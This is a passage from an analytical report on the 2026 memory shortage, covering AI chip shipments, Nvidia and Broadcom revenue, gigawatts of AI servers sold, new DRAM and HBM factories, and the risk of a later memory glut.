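Tariffs added to the cost of devices in the United States. After the Supreme Court struck down the government's broad tariffs in February 2026, the government moved to impose a 10% tariff on imports and wanted to raise it to 15%, according to IDC. If a phone's memory cost rose by $100, such a tariff would add another $10 to $15.

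## What happened to AI chip shipments in 2026

AI chip sales kept growing quickly during the memory shortage. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It had grown roughly sixfold in 2023, when AI companies were buying Nvidia's new H100s.

There were some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. Nvidia had not booked any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026, so the signs may also reflect a lull between chip generations.

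### Computing power sold

Epoch AI infers Nvidia's chip sales from Nvidia's revenue and estimated chip prices. This method gives an estimate of 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs sold by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million Nvidia announced.

Rising memory costs make the method riskier because Nvidia may raise chip prices to cover them, and a price rise that Epoch AI missed would look like growth in shipments. For example, if Nvidia earns $10 billion from a chip and Epoch AI assumes a price of $40,000, the estimate is 250,000 chips. If Nvidia has raised the price to $50,000, the true number is 200,000.

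In January 2026, Epoch AI had given a faster growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. It described this as growth in the world's total computing capacity, but it had fitted the trend to quarterly sales, as it did in October. The difference is the period. The January trend starts in 2022 and so includes the surge of 2023, while the October one starts in 2024. Adding up the January data by quarter, in H100-equivalents, gives both rates:

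| Period | Designers included | Sales in first quarter | Sales in last quarter | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 to Q1 2024 | Nvidia, Google | 0.12 million | 0.69 million | 5.9-fold |
| Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 | All | 0.92 million | 3.89 million | 2.6-fold |

The total stock of chips responds more slowly than sales do. It grew about 2.9-fold in 2025, from 6.9 million H100-equivalents to roughly 20 million. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too.

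The memory shortage is unlikely to explain why growth fell from sixfold. Sales in early 2023 were so small that they could multiply easily, and growth had already slowed by 2024, when chip packaging was scarcer than memory.

Comparing the quarters before and after HBM became the tightest input in 2025 is more useful, but a moderate slowdown would be hard to detect. If the shortage cut growth from 2.5-fold to 2-fold a year at the start of 2026, sales would be 11% below the old trend after six months. Epoch AI's 90% range for sales of Nvidia's B300 in a single quarter runs from 15% below the central estimate to 18% above it. Some of that error is the same every quarter and doesn't affect the growth rate, but the rest is probably still large enough to obscure an 11% shortfall in two quarters of data.

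### TPUs and the capacity to run agents

Google's chips show how uneven quarterly shipments are. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November that Broadcom, which handles production of Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. The number of chips rose about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the chips were also more powerful.

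Part of this was a recovery from a weak quarter. According to the January data, Google bought about 780,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2025, with the combined computing power of about 800,000 H100s. Unless Epoch AI has since revised those figures, the number of TPUs hardly changed in a year while their computing power grew 2.5-fold. Google still needed more HBM, because the TPU v7, which was only starting to ship in 2025, is what Epoch AI calls a memory-heavy chip.

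CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports a very different growth rate, with Broadcom's shipments of custom accelerators more than tripling. Both rates could be right if Broadcom measured shipments in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs Google about $11,700 and its predecessor $4,100, so switching to the newer chip could roughly triple Broadcom's sales without any increase in the number of chips.

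Epoch AI also estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the computing power of its chips grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure uses a new index that compares chips by memory and chip-to-chip connections as well as arithmetic speed, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. By these estimates, each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before (4.6 ÷ 2.6).

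Memory-related performance was thus improving faster than arithmetic performance during a memory shortage. The older measure, H100-equivalents, understates how much useful capacity AI companies gained because it leaves out the memory-related improvement. But the index measures the hardware's potential performance, and it includes chips that customers had bought but not yet installed.

### Nvidia's revenue

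Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it, up 110%. The company forecast close to $130 billion for the next quarter, according to Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*.

These figures mix price and volume. Computation per dollar normally doubles about every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, or by about 32% a year. The 2.1-fold rise in data-centre revenue could therefore mean quite different things:

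| Change in computing power per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|
| Up 32%, the usual rate | 2.8-fold |
| None | 2.1-fold |
| Down 20% | 1.7-fold |

The growth is consistent with Epoch AI's 2.5-fold trend, but also with a marked slowdown that higher prices concealed.

Nvidia kept 74.8% of its revenue after the direct cost of its products, up from 73.4% a year earlier, so its prices had kept up with its costs. Those costs rose 1.9-fold, from $15.2 billion to $29.2 billion. If components also became more expensive, the quantity Nvidia used grew less than 1.9-fold. But Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reported that rising costs had led the company to revise its pricing strategy for its 2028 fiscal year.

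### How many gigawatts

The chips that the world bought in the third quarter of 2025 had a combined rated power of about 2.1 gigawatts, according to the January data. Since then, computing power sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI finds that leading chips become roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. The power of the chips sold should therefore grow by

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times a year.

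At that rate, the chips sold in 2026 draw about 14 gigawatts. The servers that hold them draw more, because they also contain ordinary processors, memory and networking equipment. A GB200 rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, 1.5 times the rated power of its 72 GPUs. Applying that ratio to all the chips brings the total to about 22 gigawatts.

Customers also take time to install what they buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* considered delays of one and two quarters. If the delay stays the same, the capacity that started running in 2026 is:

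| Delay between sale and use | Rated power of chips | Power of whole servers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 GW | 22 GW |
| One quarter | 12 GW | 19 GW |
| Two quarters | 11 GW | 16 GW |

These totals exclude cooling, are extrapolated from 2025, and include a forecast for the last months of 2026. If sales had grown only 2-fold a year, the lowest figure would be just under 15 gigawatts. But Epoch AI's count of Blackwell chips was lower than Nvidia's own, which suggests that the starting figure of 2.1 gigawatts is too low.

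Nvidia's revenue provides a rough check on the trend estimate. Epoch AI says that the power drawn per dollar of AI chips has stayed about the same. Nvidia's chips accounted for 1.3 of the 2.1 gigawatts sold in the third quarter of 2025. Its revenue rose 2.1-fold over the next year, which implies 2.7 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026. If Nvidia's share of the power did not change, the industry sold about 4.5 gigawatts of chips that quarter, somewhat more than the 3.8 gigawatts implied by the trend. Higher prices per watt could explain the difference.

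In 2026 the industry sold about as much AI capacity, measured in power, as in all earlier years combined. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January that all the AI chips sold before 2026 required over 10 gigawatts, which seems to count the chips alone. The rated power in the January data adds up to 10.9 gigawatts by September 2025.

Satellite images could provide a more direct count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of sites based on these images and building permits, but in September 2026 the database covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Scaling its figures up to the whole world would require assuming that the other sites grew at the same rate.

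### Was memory the cause of any delay?

Nvidia's Rubin chips needed HBM4, which memory makers could supply in volume only after it passed Nvidia's tests, a process called qualification. A long delay in qualification would have held up Rubin even if Nvidia had enough of everything else.

Nvidia's Rubin arrived on schedule. The company had planned to increase production in the second half of 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*. Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July, but Vera Rubin systems brought in $20 billion in the quarter to late October, almost a fifth of its data-centre revenue.

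So qualification did not delay Rubin beyond its planned half-year, though it could have made the launch smaller or later within those six months. Nvidia had also reportedly lowered the speed it required of HBM4. If it did so to get enough stacks, the shortage partly led to slower chips rather than fewer chips.

The move to shorter HBM stacks is the most direct evidence that memory limited the number of accelerators. SK Hynix said scarcity was the reason for the move. The company has an interest in describing its product as scarce, but its customers did accept less memory per chip.

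Epoch AI also wrote that HBM was "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production in late 2025. In November 2025, an analyst asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, whether power, financing, memory or chip manufacturing was the biggest bottleneck. According to a summary by VectorShift, a software company, Huang answered that all four were constraints at such a rate of growth and that Nvidia could solve them by planning with its suppliers. He was addressing investors, whom he had reason to reassure.

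Broadcom's results suggest that companies could avoid the worst of the shortage by reserving supply early. Its AI chip revenue rose 221% in its third quarter of 2026, and it said it had secured enough supply to double its AI revenue to about $115 billion in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. It also began shipping two new designs, Google's TPU 8i and OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeno. Memory may still have been scarce for Broadcom's competitors, who could not buy the supply it had reserved.

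Some companies faced other bottlenecks. Google could get only slightly more TSMC capacity for 2026, according to Patel, so extra HBM alone would not have let it build many more TPUs. Finished chips may also have to wait for a building, a power connection or the rest of the server.

That last wait probably kept many chips idle. Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI estimated that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on whether installation took two quarters or one. That would leave 20 to 40% of all the computing power sold by then unused. A shortage of HBM cannot explain this gap, because the chips already had their HBM when they were sold.

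However, normal installation times can produce an idle share this large. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, an installation time of one quarter leaves about a fifth of the stock waiting to be installed, and two quarters leave more than a third. Some servers may also have waited for ordinary DRAM or CPUs, both of which were scarce, so delays after delivery are not always due to power or construction.

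According to Epoch AI, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so the largest projects had no obvious shortage of power. But companies that build at that scale can install their own generators, and the figure does not cover smaller operators, which may have been waiting for grid connections.

Inventories would help to distinguish the causes. If HBM is the bottleneck, processor dies pile up before packaging. If the dies or the packaging are the bottleneck, memory makers accumulate HBM. If customers lack power or buildings, finished accelerators pile up in warehouses. According to TrendForce, memory suppliers' inventories were at historic lows in the second quarter of 2026, which suggests that memory was not piling up for lack of other parts. But that figure covered memory generally, and HBM is a small part of the total.

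### The early-2026 forecasts

By early December 2026 most of the forecasts could be given at least a provisional score:

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Memory caps AI at 15 gigawatts (Alderson, citing Macquarie) | Contradicted |
| Memory slows the buildout but does not stop it (Patel) | Borne out that it did not stop; the size of the slowdown is undecided |
| The United States adds about 20 gigawatts in 2026 (Patel) | Undecided |
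| EUV machines become the limit from 2028 or 2029 (Patel) | Undecided |
| AI outbids other buyers, at a higher price (Gartner) | Borne out |
| Makers meet 60% of demand by the end of 2027 (Nikkei Asia) | Undecided |
| Demand for tokens outgrows capacity (Epoch AI) | Undecided |
| The largest firms keep scaling until 2030 by taking a larger share (International AI Safety Report) | Undecided |
| AI data centres triple their electricity use from 2025 to 2030 (IEA) | Undecided, but probably too low |

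The forecast cap of 15 gigawatts was too low whether it covered two years or only 2026. If it covered two years, at 7.5 gigawatts a year, the industry passed it long before the end of the second year. If it covered only 2026, the total was about 16 gigawatts even assuming a delay of two quarters between sale and use. That is only slightly above the cap, but a memory shortage would limit how many accelerators companies could make, not how quickly customers could install them, so the 22 gigawatts of chips sold is the fairer comparison.

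Patel's 20 gigawatts covers only the United States. The estimates above give 16 to 22 gigawatts of servers for the whole world, so his figure looks high unless it includes cooling. If cooling and electrical losses added a quarter, the world's total would be 20 to 27 gigawatts, and the United States would need at least three-quarters of that to reach Patel's figure. This is possible, but checking it would require a count of American sites.

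Gartner was right about who would lose memory, since lower phone and computer sales freed about as much as it had forecast. But it underestimated how much prices would rise. It expected DRAM revenue to grow 151% in 2026, and makers had almost reached that growth after three quarters. By TrendForce's figures they had earned $444 billion by then, about 2.5 times their revenue for all of 2025 (assuming that neither of the first two quarters of 2025 was better than the third).

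The forecast that the buildout would become more expensive also implied that AI companies would keep getting more accelerators as long as they could outbid others. They clearly got more computing power, but it is less certain that they got more chips, because the number of TPUs was nearly flat. Epoch AI, however, attributes the worldwide growth in computing power to both higher production and better chips.

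The deadline for the 60% forecast is a year away. In October, SK Hynix was filling less than half of its customers' requests for HBM, but those requests may be inflated, and the forecast might have referred to all DRAM, not just HBM.

In its May study, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year while demand for tokens grew about tenfold. Computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, which would bring a crunch sooner. Measured by the newer index of agent work, capacity grew 4.6-fold, which would delay the crunch. If demand did grow tenfold, the ratio of demand to capacity rises 3.8-fold a year by the first measure and 2.2-fold by the second.

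The largest AI developers seem to be gaining share. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had around 20 to 30% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling, both faster than the world's computing power was growing. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power because a company may pay more for the same machines.

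The world's chips are growing 2.6-fold a year, so a firm that starts with 25% of them and wants to grow 4-fold a year would need 40% after 1.1 years and all of them after 3.2 years. It therefore couldn't sustain that growth until 2030 by increasing its share alone.

The IEA's forecast covers electricity use through 2030, rather than capacity. If the power of the world's AI servers roughly doubled in 2026, electricity use will have to grow by only about 10% a year after that to triple by 2030. A slump or the retirement of many old chips could slow growth to that rate, but there was little sign of either, as H100s from 2023 were still renting at high prices.

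### How many more chips would there have been?

High prices show that buyers wanted more memory than the makers could produce, but not how many more AI chips the industry would have built with enough memory, because another shortage would then have limited production.

Epoch AI's component estimates, which end in 2025, allow a rough upper limit for that year's last quarter. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used 84% of the world's CoWoS packaging. Suppose that they could have had unlimited HBM and all of the remaining packaging as well. Their output of accelerators could then have risen by a factor of at most

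100 ÷ 84 ≈ 1.19.

An extra 19% would have equaled a little over two months of growth in computing power sold, which grows 2.5-fold a year. The four designers used more than 90% of packaging over the whole of 2025, which left room for at most 11% more.

In the short run, the real gain would probably have been even smaller, because other companies were using some of that packaging. Epoch AI also cautions that its remainder indicates a direction and is not a precise measure of unused capacity. Over a longer period, the limit could be too low, because TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the number of chips its customers expect to make. If everyone had expected plentiful HBM from 2024 onwards, TSMC might have built more of that capacity, and cloud companies might have started more data centres.

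It is also wrong to divide the missing memory by the amount in one accelerator. In the earlier example of HBM stacks, 1,200 DRAM dies make 100 stacks of 12 or 150 stacks of 8. If a maker could supply 1,800 dies, designers might go back to the taller stacks:

1,800 ÷ 12 = 150 stacks.

They would have 50% more memory and the same number of accelerators. Each accelerator could serve more users or longer conversations, but a count of chips or H100-equivalents would not change.

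A proper estimate would need figures for the HBM, packaging, logic wafers and finished data-centre space available in each quarter of 2026, and the date when each input reached each chip designer. For example, if Nvidia's processor dies regularly waited six weeks for HBM, the shortage was delaying output by up to six weeks, provided packaging capacity was available during that time.

The hardest number to obtain is how much buyers would have ordered if memory had cost less. Order books exaggerate it. Take-or-pay contracts are a better guide, but they cover future years, and buyers sign them partly to insure against another shortage. An economist could instead estimate how cloud companies change their orders when server prices change, but that is difficult when nearly everything else in the market, including AI revenue, is changing too.

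Changes in supply at a single memory maker would provide a clearer test of whether memory limited shipments. When a maker passes qualification for a new generation of HBM, it can suddenly sell far more to a particular chip designer, for reasons that have little to do with that designer's demand. Memory had been the limit if accelerator shipments jump a few months later, but something else was if HBM accumulates in stock. The test would require monthly delivery figures for each maker and designer, which the companies treat as commercial secrets.

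## New memory factories and forecasts for 2027 to 2030

All three big memory makers were expanding at the end of 2026, but much of the new capacity would not produce chips before 2028. The dates below for Micron's main projects come from its June 2026 earnings call and from Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026), which covers Micron's September results.

| Site | Product | Construction in mid-2026 | First output |
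|---|---|---|---|
| Tongluo, Taiwan (bought) | DRAM | Building already complete | Mid-2027 |
| Idaho, first factory | DRAM | Well under way | Mid-2027 |
| Idaho, second factory | DRAM | Well under way | Late 2028 |
| Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM, especially HBM | Just begun | Second half of 2028 |
| Singapore | NAND flash | Under way | Second half of 2028 |
| New York, first factory | DRAM | Begun in January | 2030 |

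The Hiroshima expansion will cost 1.5 trillion yen, or about $9.3 billion, according to *Micron breaks ground on Hiroshima expansion to boost AI memory chip production* (Hsiao, 2026). In July, Micron raised its planned investment in American factories and technology to more than $250 billion through 2035 and said it wanted to make 40% of its DRAM in the United States, according to *Micron commits $250 billion to US chip buildout* (Chen, 2026). Spread evenly over the remaining nine and a half years, that is about $26 billion a year, close to what Micron invested worldwide in fiscal 2026.

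High prices have done little to bring these dates forward. In September 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from Idaho in the second half of 2027, and by June 2026 it expected them in mid-2027. The New York factory has been delayed. In 2024 Micron expected meaningful output there in fiscal 2028 at the earliest. Builders poured the first concrete in July 2026. That month 박 (2026), in *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*, expected DRAM production to start in 2029, but Micron's date in September was 2030.

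The Hiroshima date also looks optimistic. Micron will start moving machines into the building in the second half of 2028, according to Evertiq's *Micron breaks ground on new cleanroom at Hiroshima facility* (2026). The company expects the first output in the same half-year, so large-scale production before 2029 would be surprising.

SK Hynix's main new site is Yongin, where some customers had offered to pay for the first phase. The site could add to DRAM supply from 2028, according to *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026). Samsung is investing $34 billion in HBM, according to *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026). That is more than three times the price of the Hiroshima expansion.

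### Why the money takes years to become memory

Two of Micron's projects show how much of the delay comes from constructing the building. The first phase at Hiroshima and the factory Micron bought at Tongluo each have about 300,000 square feet of clean room. At Hiroshima, the first machines will arrive two to two and a half years after construction began. At Tongluo, the clean room already existed, so Micron expected to ship meaningful quantities by mid-2027, a quarter earlier than first planned. It has since begun a second clean room of similar size there, with space for EUV machines.

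However, there are few existing buildings to buy. Mehrotra said new ones are delayed by long construction times everywhere, a shortage of skilled construction workers, complicated permits, and the need for a large supply of electricity. A company can pay construction workers more, but some of those it hires will come from other chip factory projects.

Once the clean room is ready, the maker still needs months to install its machines and reduce defects. It needs longer for HBM, which also has to pass the customer's tests.

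Suppose that a factory installs its machines evenly over its first year, while its yield (the share of chips that work) rises from 40% to 90%. After a fraction *t* of the year it is producing *t* × (0.4 + 0.5*t*), compared with 0.9 when mature. Adding up the first six months gives 0.071, so by then the factory has made

0.071 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 8%

of a normal year's output. Over the following twelve months it makes 83%. If the first Idaho factory follows this pattern, it will add very little memory in 2027 and most of its capacity in 2028. That fits Mehrotra's expectation that industry supply would improve gradually in 2028.

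### Could the makers have expanded faster?

Micron and Samsung had plenty of money. Micron's revenue in the fiscal year that ended on 3 September 2026 was $133.2 billion. Its operating profit was $99.3 billion and its net profit $85.0 billion, each about ten times the previous year's, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). Samsung made an operating profit of roughly $80 billion in the third quarter alone, more than twice its $34 billion investment in HBM.

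Micron generated $89.7 billion of cash from its operations and had $62.3 billion left after investment, 凤凰网 reported. Its net investment was therefore $27.4 billion, about a fifth of its revenue. Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026) reported that in March Micron had forecast at least $25 billion, when analysts expected $22.4 billion, and had said that spending would rise by more than $10 billion in fiscal 2027. In September it raised the 2027 plan again, mainly to open clean rooms from late 2028.

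But Micron's investment grew more slowly than its sales. Micron (2026) reported spending $19.6 billion on property and equipment in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, or 25% of its revenue, compared with $10.2 billion, or 39%, a year earlier. In the 2026 period, it also repaid $9.4 billion of debt, and its cash rose from $9.6 billion to $25.0 billion.

Physical limits convincingly explain the shortage of memory in 2026 and 2027, because a clean room started after prices began to rise could not have been finished in time. Micron bought an existing clean room, signed a multi-year supply agreement with ASML for EUV machines, and worked with other suppliers to get equipment sooner. Memory makers contributed to the shortage earlier, by limiting expansion in 2023 and 2024 while they recovered from heavy losses.

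The makers had more control over supply in 2029 and 2030, and fear of a glut probably did limit their investment for those years. Mehrotra told investors that the new long-term contracts gave Micron greater confidence in its investments, which suggests that Micron would have built less without the contracts. Investors also wanted caution. Bloomberg reported that Micron's spending plans had overshadowed an otherwise positive forecast. A company acting alone would have the same reasons to be careful with factories that open four years later, so this caution doesn't show that the makers coordinated a shortage.

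### CXMT and Chinese HBM

China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, has more reason to expand because it is still gaining customers. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in about $17 billion, or 9% of world DRAM revenue. If it sold at the industry's average price, it was making about 4.5 billion gigabytes a year, equal to a third of the DRAM in all the phones and computers sold.

CXMT can ease the shortage for AI companies without selling to them, because a phone maker that buys from CXMT leaves more of other manufacturers' memory for other buyers. The effect is limited by how many buyers outside China are willing and allowed to use Chinese chips.

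CXMT has made much less progress in HBM. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company was producing small quantities of HBM3E and had sent samples in October to two AI chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. HBM3E dates from 2023, and the big three had moved on to HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* gave 2027 as a possible date for CXMT's mass production of HBM3E.

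Only 20 to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E worked, according to *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026). *Китайская CXMT начнёт производство передовой памяти HBM3E* (ServerNews, 2026) traced the report to Reuters, whose sources put the yield at a little over 20%. *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (EconoTimes, 2026) compared CXMT's yield with about 70% at SK Hynix.

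Low yield makes HBM very expensive in wafers. If SK Hynix gives up three bits of ordinary DRAM for each bit of HBM, and CXMT differs only in yield, then CXMT gives up

3 × 70 ÷ 30 = 7 to 3 × 70 ÷ 20 = 10.5 bits.

CXMT would have to charge 7 to 10.5 times as much per bit for HBM3E as for ordinary DRAM to earn the same amount from a wafer of either. Few customers with a choice of supplier would pay that. Chinese chip designers have little choice, because American export rules stop the big three memory makers from shipping them HBM. CXMT may also accept poor returns for a while in order to learn the process, as every maker had to.

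The same controls slow that learning, because the United States restricts sales to China of the machines for making HBM, and China cannot buy ASML's EUV machines. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) found in November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own HBM without saying who made it. For the next few years, CXMT is more likely to affect the world market through ordinary DRAM than through HBM. It could become a serious problem for the big three if it keeps building during a slump while they cut back, as Samsung did when its Japanese rivals cut back.

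### More bits from each wafer

Makers can also increase supply by improving the chips. In 2026 Micron was rolling out its newest DRAM process, 1-gamma, across its factories, and it planned to start volume production on the next one, 1-delta, in the second half of 2027. Its HBM is one process generation behind. Micron makes HBM4 on the older 1-beta process and planned to start volume production of HBM4E, on 1-gamma, in 2027.

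The gain in supply is smaller than the gain in density, because a finer process has more steps and needs more machines. Suppose that a new process fits 30% more bits on a wafer, but each wafer needs 10% more clean-room space. A factory that is already full then produces

1.3 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.18

times as many bits, an increase of 18%. It also loses some output while engineers replace the machines. Mehrotra expected Micron's average cost per bit of DRAM to rise, because of more complex products and the expense of new factories. If other makers' costs rise too, prices may not return to their old level even when memory is plentiful.

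A change in the shape of the memory cell could help more. In current designs a cell occupies an area of about 6*F*², where *F* is roughly the width of the finest line that the process can print. By standing the transistor upright, engineers hope to reduce this to 4*F*², which would fit 50% more cells into the same area without finer printing. The whole chip would gain less. If cells cover 60% of it and the other circuits stay the same, the chip shrinks to

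0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 = 0.8

of its old size, so a wafer holds 25% more bits.

Three-dimensional DRAM would lay memory cells on their sides and build them in many layers, as makers already do with NAND flash. A cell on its side takes up more floor area, so the first layers only make up for that loss. If each cell needed ten times the area, a chip would need 10 layers to match an ordinary one and 30 to hold three times as much. DRAM is harder to build this way than NAND because every cell needs a capacitor as well as a transistor. Makers planned it for around the end of the decade, so it is unlikely to add much memory before 2030.

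CXMT is turning to "custom 3D DRAM" to get around American controls on HBM equipment, according to *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026). The phrase can also describe ordinary DRAM dies bonded on top of a processor, and it probably does here, since CXMT wants a substitute for HBM. Bonding would provide more bandwidth but no more bits per wafer.

### How long forecasters expect the shortage to last

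Most of the forecasts current in late 2026 came from companies that sell memory. *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reported forecasts from SK Hynix and Team Group, a Taiwanese company that builds modules from memory chips it buys. Samsung's forecast comes from *Samsung* (Chen, 2026), and that of Ingenic, a Chinese maker of specialized memory, comes from *Ingenic says DRAM foundry capacity strain won't ease until 2H27* (DIGITIMES, 2026). The research firm Sigmaintell disagreed with these companies about 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Sigmaintell*).

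| Forecaster | Forecast | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Team Group (November) | Worst until mid-2027, no price falls that year, balance in late 2028 at the earliest | Earns more when module prices rise |
| Samsung (July) | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 | Was moving customers to multi-year contracts |
| Micron (September) | Supply short in 2027 and 2028, no date for balance | Same as Samsung |
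| SK Hynix (October) | Shortage until 2030 | Same as Samsung |
| Ingenic (July) | No relief in contract manufacturing of DRAM before late 2027 | Sells memory |
| Sigmaintell (September) | Gap narrows significantly in 2027, possible downturn in 2029 | Sells market research |

A memory maker that is asking customers to sign five-year contracts has a reason to predict a long shortage. Team Group also profits from the shortage, with record revenue in the third quarter and a gross margin of 49.3%, up from 42.8% in the second. But the shortage hurts the company too. Its chief executive, Gerry Chen, said suppliers were not delivering the full volume under its contracts, so it had to buy the rest on the spot market for 30 to 50% more.

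The makers also cite the number of orders they cannot fill. The head of Micron's Japanese subsidiary said customers were getting about 50% of the DRAM they asked for, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028* (2026). As with earlier figures of this kind, some customers had probably asked for more than they needed.

Comparing supply growth with AI growth is a better test. Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments to grow by a little over 20% in both 2027 and 2028, about the same as in 2026. If makers ship 50 billion gigabytes in 2026 and shipments then grow 22% a year, annual shipments will rise by 11 billion gigabytes in 2027 and by another 13.4 billion in 2028.

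On the trend estimated earlier, the servers sold each year would go from 22 gigawatts in 2026 to 40 in 2027 and 71 in 2028. A GPU in Nvidia's GB300, with its share of the processor's memory, uses 528 gigabytes of DRAM, or the equivalent of 1,104 if HBM counts three to one. The right figure lies somewhere between, because Micron's forecast already allows for some of the wafers that HBM will take. At 1.9 kilowatts per GPU, the growth in AI would need:

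| Year | Growth in AI servers sold | DRAM needed for it | Share of new supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18 GW | 5.0–10.5 billion GB | 45–95% |
| 2028 | 31 GW | 8.6–18.0 billion GB | 64–134% |

If AI continues to grow on its current trend, it could use all the additional memory in 2028, and phone makers could not regain the supply they lost. The memory makers' forecasts are plausible if that trend continues, but they would be wrong if AI companies slowed down or learned to use much less memory per gigawatt.

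Sigmaintell expects both more capacity and a change in demand. It may be counting on more output from CXMT than Micron is, or on further falls in phone and computer sales. Its forecast for 2027 could be right even if prices don't fall, because prices can keep rising while the gap between supply and demand narrows. Sigmaintell and the head of Team Group both expect the market to be closer to balance by late 2028. SK Hynix's date of 2030 is the outlier among the companies, though Gartner had also predicted a tight market through that year.

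Higher HBM prices could make ordinary memory scarcer in 2027, even as total capacity grows. Micron has already agreed to sell most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, and it expects the gap in profitability between ordinary DRAM and HBM to narrow. Memory makers would then have less reason to keep making DDR5 on wafers that could be used for HBM.

### How the shortage could become a glut

Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, expects the new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. Herbst reported Shih's warning that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. Castellano also thinks the main danger will come when the factories start up. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Howell (2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks. None of the three sells memory, although Castellano writes for investors.

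Much of the new capacity will arrive at about the same time, as it did after the factory announcements of 1995 and 1996. The second Idaho factory and the factories in Hiroshima and Yongin are all due to start adding DRAM around 2028.

AI spending would not have to fall for prices to collapse. Suppose that data centres buy 55% of all DRAM and want 40% more each year, while other buyers want the same amount as before. Total demand then grows by 22% (0.55 × 0.40), just enough to absorb the new supply. If data centres want only 10% more one year, total demand grows by 5.5%, and makers have

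1.22 ÷ 1.055 ≈ 1.16

times as much memory as buyers want at the old price. If each 1% fall in price raises purchases by only 0.2%, as in the earlier examples, the price has to fall by about half. At 0.5%, it falls by a quarter. The smaller fall is perhaps more likely at first, because phone makers would put back the memory they had removed. On the other hand, customers with large stocks could stop buying for several months.

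About 20 significant companies made DRAM in the 1990s. Today's three largest makers can slow construction more easily than 20 could, and they can leave a finished clean room without machines until they need it. But none of them wants to lose share to the others or to CXMT, and they will keep operating factories that are already running.

A rally in memory shares stalled in July as investors began to worry about oversupply, according to Wang, but by the end of September Micron's shares had risen 273% since January.

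### Would the contracts hold?

Memory makers argue that this boom is different mainly because of their new long-term contracts. By September, Micron had signed 26 take-or-pay agreements and expected them to bring in more than 35% of its revenue through 2030. Customers had committed $32 billion as security, mostly in cash deposits, up from $22 billion in June. Much of that money has arrived. 凤凰网 reported that Micron's long-term contract liabilities to customers rose from $0.6 billion to $12.9 billion in a single quarter.

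The take-or-pay terms still bind the buyer if AI spending falls. A company like Microsoft could afford to pay for memory it did not need, and would probably prefer that to losing its deposit and its place in the queue for the next generation of HBM. An AI company that depended on investors for cash might be unable to pay, and several such companies could fail at the same time.

The contracts protect Micron's income much less well than its sales volume. Suppose that market prices fall by 80% from their level in mid-2026, that contract customers pay the estimated floor of 40%, and that volumes stay the same. With 35% of its sales under contract, Micron's revenue would be

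0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 20 = 27

for every 100 it had earned before. Without the contracts it would be 20. Since memory that sold for 100 in the spring of 2026 cost about 15 to make, the contracts would raise Micron's gross profit from 5 to 12. It would avoid the losses of 2023, but its revenue would still fall by almost three-quarters. (This is slightly generous, because some of the contracts have no price floor.) If Micron reaches its goal of putting half its revenue under such agreements, the result is 30.

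The contracts also do not reduce a surplus. A data-centre owner that must accept memory it does not need will stop buying elsewhere or try to resell some of it, which lowers the price for everyone without a contract. The contracts may make a surplus more likely, because they have encouraged Micron to build more. Most of them expire at the end of 2030, the year Micron expects the first wafers from New York.
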